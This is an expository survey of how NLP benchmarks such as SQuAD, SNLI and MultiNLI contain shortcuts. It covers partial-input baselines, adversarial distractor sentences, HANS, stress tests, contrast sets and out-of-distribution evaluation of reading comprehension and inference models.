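In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) ran the equivalent test on reading comprehension datasets. For SQuAD they used QANet, one of the leading models that year. They removed the information in the questions by pairing passages with questions at random. They removed the information in the passages by replacing them with random words and scattering the possible answers among them. QANet's F1 score was 79.1 with the normal data, 14.8 without useful questions and 4.0 without useful passages.

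Other datasets did much worse on this test. On the Children's Book Test, one model filled in missing verbs more accurately without the story (55.7%) than with it (52.5%). Kaushik and Lipton said SQuAD was designed with unusual care.

SQuAD's good result is partly due to its format, which makes a high score nearly impossible for a model given only the question or only the passage. Each answer is a span of the passage, so the question alone is almost useless. Each paragraph comes with about five questions, so even a model that had found all five answers would be right only about a fifth of the time without the question, because it would have no way to tell which answer matched.

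A shortcut that uses both the question and the passage works much better. *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) illustrates it with a question about when building activity took place on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage names two palaces and the church, each followed by its dates. "When" calls for a date, so a reader can find the correct answer, 1688–1692, by choosing the date closest to "St. Kazimierz Church" and needs to understand almost nothing else in the passage.

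Weissenborn and colleagues built this rule into a simple model. For every phrase of up to ten words, the model computes one score for how well the phrase fits the expected type of answer, and another for how many words from the question occur within 5, 10 and 20 words on either side. It adds the two scores and picks the phrase with the highest total. They also built FastQA, which replaces most of these hand-made parts with an LSTM but still marks the passage words that occur in the question. FastQA was competitive with far more complicated systems, and adding a component that compared the question and passage in detail did not consistently improve it. Their analysis of its answers suggested that it mostly followed the same rule.

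Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, measured how many questions each half of the rule could handle. They used BiDAF, an earlier leading SQuAD model, and cut off the questions after the first few words:

| What BiDAF saw of the question | F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole question | 77.2 |
| First four words | 44.6 |
| First two words | 25.0 |
| First word | 14.9 |

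One question asks when hackers got into Sony Pictures' email system. The model was given only the word "When" and answered "November 2014", the only date in the passage. Four words often include more than the question type, so the score of 44.6 doesn't come entirely from guessing by type. The model still got at least half marks on 22% of the questions when it was given only two words.

Sugawara and colleagues picked out the sentence in each SQuAD passage that shared the most words with the question. That sentence contained the answer 76.3% of the time, although SQuAD's instructions had asked workers to avoid the paragraph's wording. BiDAF scored 80.6 on the questions where it did and 66.4 on the rest.

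The researchers then classed questions as hard if the model scored zero from the first two words and the answer was not in the most similar sentence. These made up 15.7% of the total, and BiDAF's F1 on them was 45.2. The researchers read 30 of the hard questions and 30 of the others. Nearly half of the usable hard questions needed outside knowledge, compared with 23% of the easy ones. But 13% of the hard questions were ambiguous, with several reasonable answers that the scoring did not accept, which partly explains the low score.

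Using these clues is less obviously cheating in SQuAD than in SNLI. People who look something up also search for a date near a name, and a correct answer is usually a phrase of the right type. The clues are not enough when a passage contains two phrases of the right type near the same keywords, but most SQuAD passages don't require a model to choose between two such phrases.

### What a partial-input test can miss

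Removing the question or the passage doesn't reveal SQuAD's shortcut, because the shortcut needs both. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed that the same thing can happen in NLI, first with an artificial dataset. They added one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F). If the premise has A, then B means entailment, D neutral and F contradiction. If it has C, then D means entailment, F neutral and B contradiction. If it has E, the meanings change again. Each code word occurs equally often with all three labels, so a model that sees only the premise or only the hypothesis can't use the code word to predict the label. A model that sees both can get every label right without understanding English.

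Feng and colleagues then looked for a real case in SNLI. A BERT classifier scored 88.3% with both sentences and 70.1% with only the hypothesis. When they added the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis, it scored 74.6%, so one extra word let it solve 15% of the pairs that had counted as hard. In one of these pairs, the classifier correctly chose contradiction when given the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the word "camera". In similar training examples, children were smiling at a camera.

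Feng and colleagues consider the noun useless to a person, so they count the gain as an artifact. That is debatable, since the noun is part of the premise and anyone who knows how people behave in photos could make the same guess. But their general point also holds for SICK. Tsuchiya's classifier found no useful patterns in SICK's hypotheses, yet Gururangan and colleagues note that earlier work had shown that negation and the number of words shared by the two sentences predict its labels well.

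## What happens when a test example is deliberately changed?

Picking a phrase of the right type near the question's keywords is a shortcut that should fail when a passage contains two such phrases. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) therefore added a sentence containing a second such phrase to the end of each SQuAD paragraph, changing nothing else.

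One of Jia and Liang's examples uses a paragraph about the oldest quarterbacks to play in a Super Bowl. The question is "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?", and a version of BiDAF correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV". This sentence is about a different man, number and game, so the correct answer is still Elway, but the model changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

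### Distracting sentences in SQuAD

Jia and Liang wrote most of these sentences with a program, in four steps:

1. Change the question's meaning. The program replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. Choose a fake answer. The program assigns the correct answer to one of 26 types and takes a ready-made answer of the same type, in this case "Central Park".
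3. Combine the two into a statement. About 50 grammatical rules turn the new question and the fake answer into "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Correct the result. Five crowdworkers each edit the sentence, and three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer.

Because of the first step, the sentence resembles an answer to the question but is about something else.

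This procedure yields up to five usable sentences for a question. In the main test, Jia and Liang tried each sentence on a model and counted only its worst answer to that question. They used 1,000 SQuAD development questions and sixteen published models, twelve of which they had not used while developing the method. The average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and no model scored above 47.

A model gets up to five chances to fail in this test, so Jia and Liang also ran a milder version with a single sentence picked at random. They gave both versions to people, taking the majority answer of three crowdworkers for each question:

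| F1 score | Original paragraph | One random distractor | Worst of up to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen models, average | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| Crowdworkers | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The human score of 79.5 understates how well people did, because different people answered each version of a paragraph and a careless mistake by any group counted. The middle column is a fairer comparison. Adding one distractor lowered the human score by 3.4 points and the models' scores by nearly 29.

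Models and people also made different errors. When the four models that Jia and Liang studied closely switched from a right answer to a wrong one, they selected words from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. People did so 27.3% of the time, so most of their new mistakes had nothing to do with that sentence. Jia and Liang read 100 of the added sentences that had misled BiDAF and found only one that could pass as an answer to the question, where the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

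The keyword explanation also fits the cases in which models stayed correct. BiDAF more often answered correctly despite the distractor when the question shared an exact four-word phrase with the original paragraph. It also did better on short questions, where changing a single word makes the distractor much less similar to the question.

Jia and Liang also added ten words of gibberish to the passage. They started with random words and repeatedly swapped them to make the model less likely to give the correct answer. The average F1 of four models fell to 6.7. This is a worst case, because the words were chosen separately for each model and usually did far less damage to the others.

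### Oversensitivity and overstability

Researchers in image recognition already knew that adding noise too faint for a person to see could make a network mislabel a photo. Jia and Liang call this *oversensitivity*, since the model's output changes even though the input's meaning stays the same. Their own distractors reveal the opposite weakness, *overstability*, in which the model treats two inputs with different meanings as equivalent.

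The sentence "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" would answer the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", although the real answer is Prague. "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" doesn't answer it, because the person and the year are wrong. An overstable model accepts both sentences because most of the words are the same.

Teaching a model to ignore small differences in wording may reduce oversensitivity but could make overstability worse.

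### What retraining fixed

An obvious fix is to add distractors to the training data. Jia and Liang generated a distractor for every SQuAD training question, without the crowdworkers' corrections, and trained BiDAF on both the original and altered paragraphs. Its score rose from 34.8 to 70.4 on the main distractor test and hardly changed on ordinary questions.

They then moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and used new fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". The retrained model scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 for a model trained without distractors. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to avoid a short list of fake answers from its training data.

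Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, removed both of these clues. They inserted the training distractors at random positions and took the fake answers from the whole of SQuAD. Their model was an improved version of BiDAF:

| Training data | Ordinary SQuAD | Distractor at the end | Distractor at the start, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 42.0 |
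| With distractors at the end | 83.8 | 79.6 | 46.9 |
| With varied distractors | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.1 |

The network could therefore learn to reject these sentences, which little in the original training data had trained it to do. However, similar programs generated the distractors for training and testing, in both cases by turning altered questions into statements, so the experiment doesn't show how the network would handle other kinds of distracting sentences.

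### Changing one word in an SNLI caption

NLI models failed on even smaller changes. *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) took premises from SNLI's training set and made hypotheses by replacing one word or short phrase. "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar", which counts as a contradiction because SNLI assumes both sentences describe the same scene. Replacing "sad" with "unhappy" gave an entailment. Crowdworkers checked the labels of all 8,193 pairs. Every replacement word already occurred in SNLI's training data.

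| | SNLI test pairs | One word replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% |
| KIM | 88.6% | 83.5% |
| People (estimate) | 87.7% | 94.1% |

The new pairs were easier than SNLI for people and much harder for the first three models. KIM is a version of ESIM with access to WordNet, a hand-built database of relations between words. A simple rule that looks up the two words in WordNet scored 85.8%, so the first three models did poorly because they lacked knowledge about words.

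About 87% of the pairs are contradictions, so always answering "contradiction" would have beaten every model in the table. Glockner and colleagues therefore recommend the set only as a supplement to the ordinary test. But the imbalance makes the type of mistake clear. ESIM got 99.7% of the synonym pairs right, probably because it tended to label almost identical sentences as entailment regardless of the changed word.

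How well ESIM did on a contradiction depended on how often it had seen the same two words in contradictions during training:

| Contradictions in training with the same two words | ESIM's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.2% |
| 1–4 | 70.6% |
| 5–9 | 91.4% |
| 10–49 | 92.1% |
| 50–99 | 97.5% |
| 100 or more | 98.5% |

ESIM scored 96.1% on pairs of colours such as "red" and "blue", which captions often mention, but 3.3% on pairs of planets such as "Mars" and "Venus", which they rarely mention. The network seems to have learned which words exclude each other largely one pair at a time.

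The models' word representations made this harder. Each word starts as a word vector, a list of numbers computed from the contexts where it appears in a large body of text. "Mexico" and "Peru" appear in similar contexts, so their vectors are similar, even though being in Mexico contradicts being in Peru. DAM, which kept these vectors fixed during training, got 46.2% of the contradictions right when the two words' vectors were moderately similar, but only 20.2% when they were nearly the same.

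### Stress tests for NLI

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, chose their changes by first reading the mistakes of a leading MultiNLI model. The most common recognisable cause, in 29% of the cases, was the number of words the two sentences shared. The model tended to predict entailment when they shared many words and neutral when they shared few. The researchers then wrote programs that produced thousands of examples of six suspected weaknesses, and tested six models trained on MultiNLI:

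| Change | Example | Accuracy of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary MultiNLI) | | 64–74% |
| One word replaced by its opposite | "I love the Cinderella story" / "I hate the Cinderella story" | 6–36% |
| A number or comparison changed | "350 pounds" / "less than 750 pounds" | 21–31% |
| A true statement added to the hypothesis | "and true is true" | 47–58% |
| A true statement with a negation added to the hypothesis | "and false is not true" | 40–52% |
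| A true statement added five times to the premise | "and true is true", repeated | 48–64% |
| A spelling mistake in the hypothesis | "teh" for "the" | 51–68% |

Random guessing would score 33%. The changes involving opposites and numbers mostly test for overstability, because the sentences look alike but differ in meaning. The other four test for oversensitivity, because the correct label stays the same.

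The programs assigned the labels, and some are wrong. When three people checked each example in a sample, at least two agreed with the label for 86% of the opposites and 91% of the number pairs. Individual labels are therefore somewhat uncertain, but labeling errors can't explain scores below 40%.

Naik and colleagues found that adding "and false is not true" led models to make more false predictions of neutral. The addition should have produced more false predictions of contradiction instead, because SNLI and MultiNLI workers often used words such as "not" in contradictions. But the extra words also reduced the proportion of shared words, and this apparently affected the models' predictions more than the negation did.

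The number and antonym tests are better evidence of a practical weakness than the "and true is true" test, since real texts contain changed numbers and opposites. Nobody writes "and true is true", and a model could be useful without handling it correctly, although people agreed with 91% of the labels for that test. *Stress Test Evaluation* became a common tool, and *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reused its examples to test transformers, the type of network that includes BERT.

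### HANS and word overlap

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, examined the reliance on shared words more closely. They suspected that NLI models had learned three simple rules, or *heuristics*, for predicting entailment:

| Heuristic | What a model using it accepts | Example of a wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any hypothesis made up of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" |
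| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" |

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) is their challenge set, a test set built to expose one suspected weakness. It has 30,000 examples from 30 sentence templates. For each heuristic, five templates produce pairs it gets right and five produce pairs it gets wrong. The vocabulary is plain, and the events remain plausible when subject and object are swapped, because a model could reject "The book read the student" without paying attention to grammar.

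McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI. When a heuristic gave the right answer, all four were at least 93% accurate. When it gave the wrong answer, they did far worse than the 50% expected from guessing:

| Model | MultiNLI test | Lexical overlap fails | Subsequence fails | Constituent fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
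| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

SPINN, which receives a grammatical analysis of each sentence along with the words, did a little better than DAM and ESIM.

HANS is also harder than MultiNLI for people. Crowdworkers averaged 76% and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowdworkers were about equally accurate whether the correct answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so they were not following the same heuristics as the models.

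Training on MultiNLI encouraged the models to adopt these rules, because its training data has 2,158 examples that support the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. In about half of the 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those with a separate rule about negation and keep the heuristic for everything else. McCoy and colleagues think any NLI dataset written by crowdworkers in this way would have the same imbalance, but they tested only MultiNLI.

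A HANS score from one trained copy of a model may not hold for other copies. One copy of BERT got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, later trained 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI. The copies all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs, but their accuracy on the swapped pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. An ordinary test score therefore can't show whether a copy has learned something about word order.

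### A gap in the data or a limit of the model?

Each of these failures has two possible explanations. The training data may have had too few examples of the relevant kind, in which case the model might need only a few more. Or the model may be unable to learn the distinction. To find out which explanation applies, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, took a trained model, trained it further on a small number of examples from a challenge set, and tested it again on both the challenge set and the original dataset.

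If the model now does well on both, the original data probably had a gap. If nothing changes, the model itself is probably limited. If the model gets worse on the original data, the challenge set may conflict with it in some way, for example because its labels follow a different pattern. The researchers used ESIM and DAM for the stress tests, and BiDAF and QANet for the distractors in SQuAD. These are the results for ESIM and BiDAF:

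| Challenge set | Score on the challenge set | Score on the original data |
|---|---|---|
| "and true is true" in the hypothesis | 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap | Stayed high |
| "and false is not true" in the hypothesis | 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap | Stayed high |
| Repeated statement in the premise | Little change | Little change |
| Spelling mistakes | Little change | Little change |
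| Numbers | 100 examples closed the whole gap | Fell substantially |
| Distractors in SQuAD | 400 examples closed over 60% of the gap | Fell substantially |

A hundred examples are less than 0.03% of MultiNLI's training data. If so few can remove a failure, it is hard to describe that failure as a deep inability to understand language. The spelling test was different. Even a version of ESIM that also processed the individual letters of each word did not adapt. (The repeated statement had lowered ESIM's accuracy by only 2.5 points in the first place, so that result matters less.)

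An improvement on the number test doesn't show that a model has learned arithmetic, because 100 sentence pairs are too few to teach it. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could get more than 80% of this challenge set right. For instance, 35% of its hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral. ESIM had probably learned the challenge set's own artifacts. Similarly, BiDAF had probably learned to disregard the last sentence of a paragraph.

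Even the quick recovery on "and true is true" may not extend to other irrelevant phrases. Naik and colleagues retrained a simple LSTM model on data that included "and false is not true". It then scored 68.9% on the test with that phrase, close to its ordinary accuracy, but only 49.0% when they used "green is not red" instead. The model had learned to ignore a particular phrase, whereas a person would ignore any irrelevant remark.

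Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, therefore varied the challenge examples between training and testing. They tested BERT on two kinds of inference, one of which depends on rewordings such as "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". BERT had learned almost nothing about these from MultiNLI, since it labelled nearly every pair as entailment. After training on 4,000 more examples, its accuracy on the contradictions rose from about zero to 90%, and it did about as well with verbs that were not in those examples. It still needed some complicated sentences in training to do well on complicated sentences, but its initial failure looks like the result of a gap in MultiNLI that more varied data can fill.

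The other kind of inference compares numbers. With enough training, BERT became almost perfect on new examples that used the same range of numbers. Under Liu and colleagues' method, this would indicate a gap in the data. But when Rozen and colleagues trained BERT on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299, its accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 training examples. They concluded that BERT had mostly memorised pairs of numbers and had an inherent weakness in comparing them.

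HANS supports both explanations. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MultiNLI, about 8% of its size, and retrained their four models. BERT and ESIM then got nearly everything right, but DAM got only 26% on the pairs where lexical overlap fails. DAM has no information about word order, so it receives the same input for "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor" and cannot learn to distinguish them from more data.

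To check whether the models had just memorised the templates, the researchers left some templates out of the added data. BERT still got all the pairs with swapped subjects and objects right when it had seen no examples of them. But when the researchers left out the passives for which the answer was "entailed", such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" paired with "The tourists supported the authors", BERT scored 0% on them. The added data still contained many passives for which the answer was "not entailed", and BERT had apparently applied that answer to all passives.

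Much of the failure of networks such as BERT and ESIM on HANS came from their training data, since the same networks could do far better when trained on different examples. But a few thousand examples from one template, or with one range of numbers, often replaced the old shortcut with a new one.

### Contrast sets

The tests described so far rely heavily on programs and templates, and each covers weaknesses that the researchers already suspected. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the people who build a dataset should also edit some of its test examples by hand. A *contrast set* is a test example together with a few of these edited versions, most of which have a different correct answer.

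One example comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions with Wikipedia passages. According to the passage, the White House has been the home of every US president since John Adams. The answer to the original question, "Does the president live in the White House?", is yes. The answer to the edited question, "Did George Washington live in the White House?", is no, because Washington came before Adams. A model that relies only on the words "president" and "White House" cannot answer both correctly.

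Gardner and colleagues explain the idea with a two-dimensional picture. Every possible example is a dot on a sheet of paper, coloured by its correct answer, and the true border between the colours is winding. If the people who wrote the dataset shared habits, their dots fill some parts of the sheet and leave others empty, and a straight line may separate the dots they wrote. Test examples from the same people fall in the same areas, so a model that has learned the straight line scores well. New dots in all the empty areas would reveal its mistakes, but there are far too many to fill. A contrast set instead adds a few dots close to one existing test dot, on both sides of the true border. If the straight line is in the wrong place there, the model will get some of them wrong.

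Let *x* be the original example and *d* a measure of the distance between two examples. The contrast set is a sample of examples *x′*, with correct answers *y′*, for which *d(x, x′)* is smaller than some limit ε. Nobody has a good formula for the distance between two sentences, so in practice experts decide what counts as a small change.

A model's *consistency* is the share of contrast sets in which it gets every example right, including the original. Suppose a model is tested on ten originals with one edit each, and gets eight originals and six edits right. Its consistency could be as high as 60%, if it also got the originals of those six edits right, or as low as 40%, if no set contained more than one mistake. Consistency tends to be lower when the sets are larger, so the figures for different datasets aren't directly comparable.

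A low score on edited examples proves that a model's decision boundary is wrong somewhere, but a high score doesn't prove that it is right, because nobody can write every possible edit. Gardner and colleagues note that the same is true of challenge sets, distractors and ordinary test sets. For instance, BiDAF looked fairly robust to distractors after its first retraining, until Jia and Liang moved them to the start of the paragraph.

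Jia and Liang kept the sentence that hurt a model's performance most, but Gardner and colleagues chose their edits without looking at a model's answers, because they wanted to test the dataset's intended skill rather than the quirks of one model. They used their edits only for testing, although other researchers have trained models on edited examples. Most edits took one to three minutes, so a set of 1,000 needed roughly 17 to 50 hours of expert work.

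They wrote contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a leading or nearly leading model on each:

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Decide whether a sentence is true of two photos | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Decide whether a film review is positive | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Decide which of two events came first | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
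| UD English | Find the word that a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Decide whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP | Answer questions that need counting, sorting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Answer questions that depend on whom a word refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Apply a background text to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
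| BoolQ | Answer yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Judge how long, how often or when things happen | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The scores are accuracy, F1 or exact match, depending on the dataset. None of the ten is SNLI or SQuAD, so this is evidence about similar ways of collecting data, and some are more similar than others. DROP is one of the closest to SQuAD, because crowdworkers wrote its questions about Wikipedia passages. BoolQ's questions came from people searching Google. Its model still lost 15 points, so examples that nobody wrote for a dataset can have gaps too. (BoolQ has only 70 contrast sets, which makes its consistency of 59.0% uncertain by about 12 points either way.)

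The UD English result shows what consistency adds. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The model got 64.7% of the originals and 46.0% of the edits right, so it must have got both right in at least 10.7% of the pairs. It did so in 17.3%, not far above that minimum. For most pairs, it seems to have chosen between the verb and the noun without taking account of what came after the preposition.

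Added difficulty may not fully explain the model's lower scores on edited examples. In a sample of 100 edits to DROP, the model did best on those that added a step of reasoning to the question, with an F1 score of 67.5. It scored 53.2 when the edit reversed part of the question, such as from "shortest" to "longest", and 47.3 when the edit changed the order of events. In the original dataset, questions about which event came first usually mention the events in the same order as the passage, so a model can often get them right without comparing any dates.

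Gardner and colleagues also tested themselves on four of the datasets, making sure that nobody answered questions they had edited:

| Dataset | People, original | People, edited | People's loss | Model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | 6.8 | 15.1 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | 3.0 | 15.2 |

The model's score fell more than the researchers' did on all four datasets. On Quoref, however, the researchers' own score fell by nearly seven points, so greater difficulty may account for almost half of the model's decline. The researchers did not report this comparison for DROP or BoolQ.

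## What happens when the text comes from a new source?

Researchers wrote distractors and contrast sets to expose mistakes, so failures on them don't show how well a model would answer ordinary questions about text from elsewhere. Miller and colleagues measured this by repeating SQuAD's procedure with text from four sources:

- 48 Wikipedia articles from the same list of 10,000 that SQuAD's creators had used, in the versions from about June 2016, when SQuAD came out;
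- *New York Times* articles from 2015;
- posts on the discussion site Reddit from January 2016;
- Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products.

Miller and colleagues matched the length of SQuAD's passages and hired crowdworkers with the same qualifications, instructions, time per paragraph and pay, adjusted for inflation. One small difference was that each job covered at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article. Each of the four test sets has between 7,938 and 10,065 questions. The researchers then ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard, exactly as submitted. They also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves.

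| F1 points lost compared with SQuAD | New Wikipedia | *New York Times* | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, average | 1.5 | 3.8 | 14.0 | 17.4 |
| BERT | 1.9 | 2.1 | 11.5 | 11.9 |
| People | 2.7 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

### Splitting the loss into three parts

A model can lose points on a new test set for three reasons. Let *S* be its score on SQuAD's test questions and *N* its score on the new ones. As before, let *a* be its score on an endless supply of examples from the original process, and let *b* be the equivalent for the new process. Then:

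S − N = (S − a) + (a − b) + (b − N)

The first term is the *adaptivity gap*. Researchers keep changes that raise a model's test score, and some of those changes help only by luck, so the score can become too high. This is called adaptive overfitting. If the scores of 100 equally good models each had a standard error of 0.3 points, the highest would probably be about 0.75 points too high. Years of submissions by competing teams could have made the problem worse.

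The second term, the *distribution gap*, is the effect of changing the source of the questions. The third, the *generalization gap*, is sampling error in the new test set. For the new Wikipedia questions, the margin of error was about 0.6 points either way.

The new Wikipedia set was meant to isolate the adaptivity gap. Its questions came from nearly the same process as SQuAD's, so the distribution gap should be small, and the total loss averaged only 1.5 points. Scores on the new set also rose almost linearly with scores on the old one. If adaptive overfitting were serious, later models should have stopped improving on the new questions, because their builders had seen more test results.

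The best models lost slightly more than older ones. XLNet, the top model, lost 2.7 points, while a version of BiDAF lost 0.7. But human scores also fell by 2.7 points, which tuning to the SQuAD test set can't explain, so the new questions were probably a little harder. Miller and colleagues found no evidence of adaptive overfitting. Scores on the public development set also matched those on the hidden test set, except for three models that had trained on the development questions.

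The leaderboard had therefore measured real progress on questions about Wikipedia. Models lost much more on Reddit and Amazon. The crowdsourcing procedure was the same, so these larger losses must come from the change of text and its effect on the questions people wrote. People answering the new questions lost only about three points, so the questions were not simply too hard or badly written.

### What made Reddit and Amazon harder?

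Miller and colleagues first considered whether the new sets had more of the kinds of question that models already answered poorly. This would lower a model's average score even if it did as well on each kind as it had on the original set.

They calculated the expected loss for every model from the mix of answer types in each test set. For Reddit, the calculation predicted a loss of two or three points, but the observed loss was 14. A similar calculation based on the grammatical difference between the question and the answer sentence predicted a loss of 1.9 points. Passage length did not explain the losses either.

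They also read 192 questions from each source and classified the reasoning required. About 20% of the Reddit questions and 19% of the Amazon questions needed world knowledge to connect different words, compared with 8% in SQuAD, but this difference explained almost none of the drop in scores. Removing malformed questions and answers from the Amazon set also had little effect, changing the average score by only 0.09 points.

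Informal writing could plausibly explain the lower scores, because models did well on the *New York Times*, whose edited prose is closer to Wikipedia's. The experiment did not test this directly.

### What the straight line means

On all four sets, a straight line predicts a model's new score from its SQuAD score quite well. For Amazon, the line accounts for 89% of the variation between models, and each extra point on SQuAD went with about 1.36 extra points on Amazon. Of two SQuAD models, the one with the higher SQuAD score would usually have been better at answering questions about product reviews.

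But readers with equal SQuAD scores can perform differently on other text. XLNet and the human readers both scored 95.1 on SQuAD, but on Amazon the human readers scored 92.1 and XLNet scored 81.7. XLNet also lost nearly 10 F1 points and 40 exact-match points on the *New York Times*, far more than a close variant of the same model did. The reasons remain unclear.

The slope also makes the better models look more robust than they may be. On Amazon, BiDAF fell from 77.2 to 56.2 and BERT fell from 92.7 to 80.8. BERT lost fewer points, but it also started with fewer mistakes. Its distance from a perfect score grew by a factor of about 2.6, from 7.3 to 19.2 points, while BiDAF's grew by a factor of about 1.9, from 22.8 to 43.8.

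Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, extended the comparison to over 350 models and 15 datasets besides SQuAD. Models trained on all of SQuAD followed much the same trend regardless of design or size. Language models that had seen no SQuAD examples, or only a few as part of their input, did better on the other datasets than fully trained models with similar SQuAD scores. The best model given a few examples did about as well on the other datasets as the best fully trained one, although its SQuAD score was more than 10 points lower. Apparently, some of what a model gains from SQuAD's training set is useful only on SQuAD.

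Scores on familiar and unfamiliar data do not always follow a straight line. In *GLUE-X* (2022), which tests models on several language tasks, the relation was extremely weak for two datasets about recognising sentences with the same meaning. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) points to three NLI comparisons in which models with higher scores on familiar data did worse on unfamiliar data. The data changed severely in these comparisons, while question answering datasets with milder changes showed a positive relation.

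### Testing on other question answering datasets

It is cheaper to test a SQuAD model on an existing dataset than to repeat SQuAD's procedure, but then the text, the questions, the workers and the rules for answers may all change at once. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, trained BERT on each of five datasets and tested each trained model on all five. They used SQuAD 2.0, the version with some unanswerable questions. These are the F1 scores of the SQuAD model and of models trained on the dataset being tested:

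| Tested on | Where the questions came from | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Trained on the tested dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Workers who saw the passage | 75.6 | 75.6 |
| Natural Questions | Google searches | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| TriviaQA | Quiz enthusiasts | 46.7 | 58.7 |
| NewsQA | Workers who saw only a headline and summary | 41.1 | 60.1 |
| QuAC | Conversations about an article | 20.2 | 33.3 |

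The SQuAD model's score fell by 29 points on TriviaQA. But even the model trained on TriviaQA scored only 58.7, so much of the fall is due to a harder test. The difference between the last two columns, which is 12 points for TriviaQA, is a better estimate of how much training on the wrong dataset lowers the score.

Even that difference can be misleading. QuAC's answers average 14 words and SQuAD's average three. If a model selects only three words of a 14-word QuAC answer, its precision is perfect but its recall is 3/14, which gives an F1 score of about 35. A low score may therefore mean that the model has learned to select answers of a different length. Sen and Saffari also removed the earlier turns of QuAC's conversations, so some of its questions may have been hard for any model to interpret.

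In *MultiQA*, Talmor and Berant (2019) controlled for training set size by training BERT on exactly 75,000 examples from each of several large datasets. The model trained on SQuAD gave an exactly correct answer to 31.8% of NewsQA questions, compared with 46.0% for the model trained on NewsQA. On SearchQA, which has questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and passages of search results, the SQuAD model scored 8.4% and the SearchQA model scored 52.2%. Across all the test datasets, training on even the best alternative dataset gave scores 31.5% lower on average than training on the same dataset used for testing.

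They also had three versions of TriviaQA with the same questions but different passages. On passages made from Google search results, a model trained on such passages got 60.7% of answers exactly right, while a model trained on Wikipedia passages got 48.4%. Since only the passages differed, this result, like Miller and colleagues' tests, shows that a new kind of text can lower accuracy by itself.

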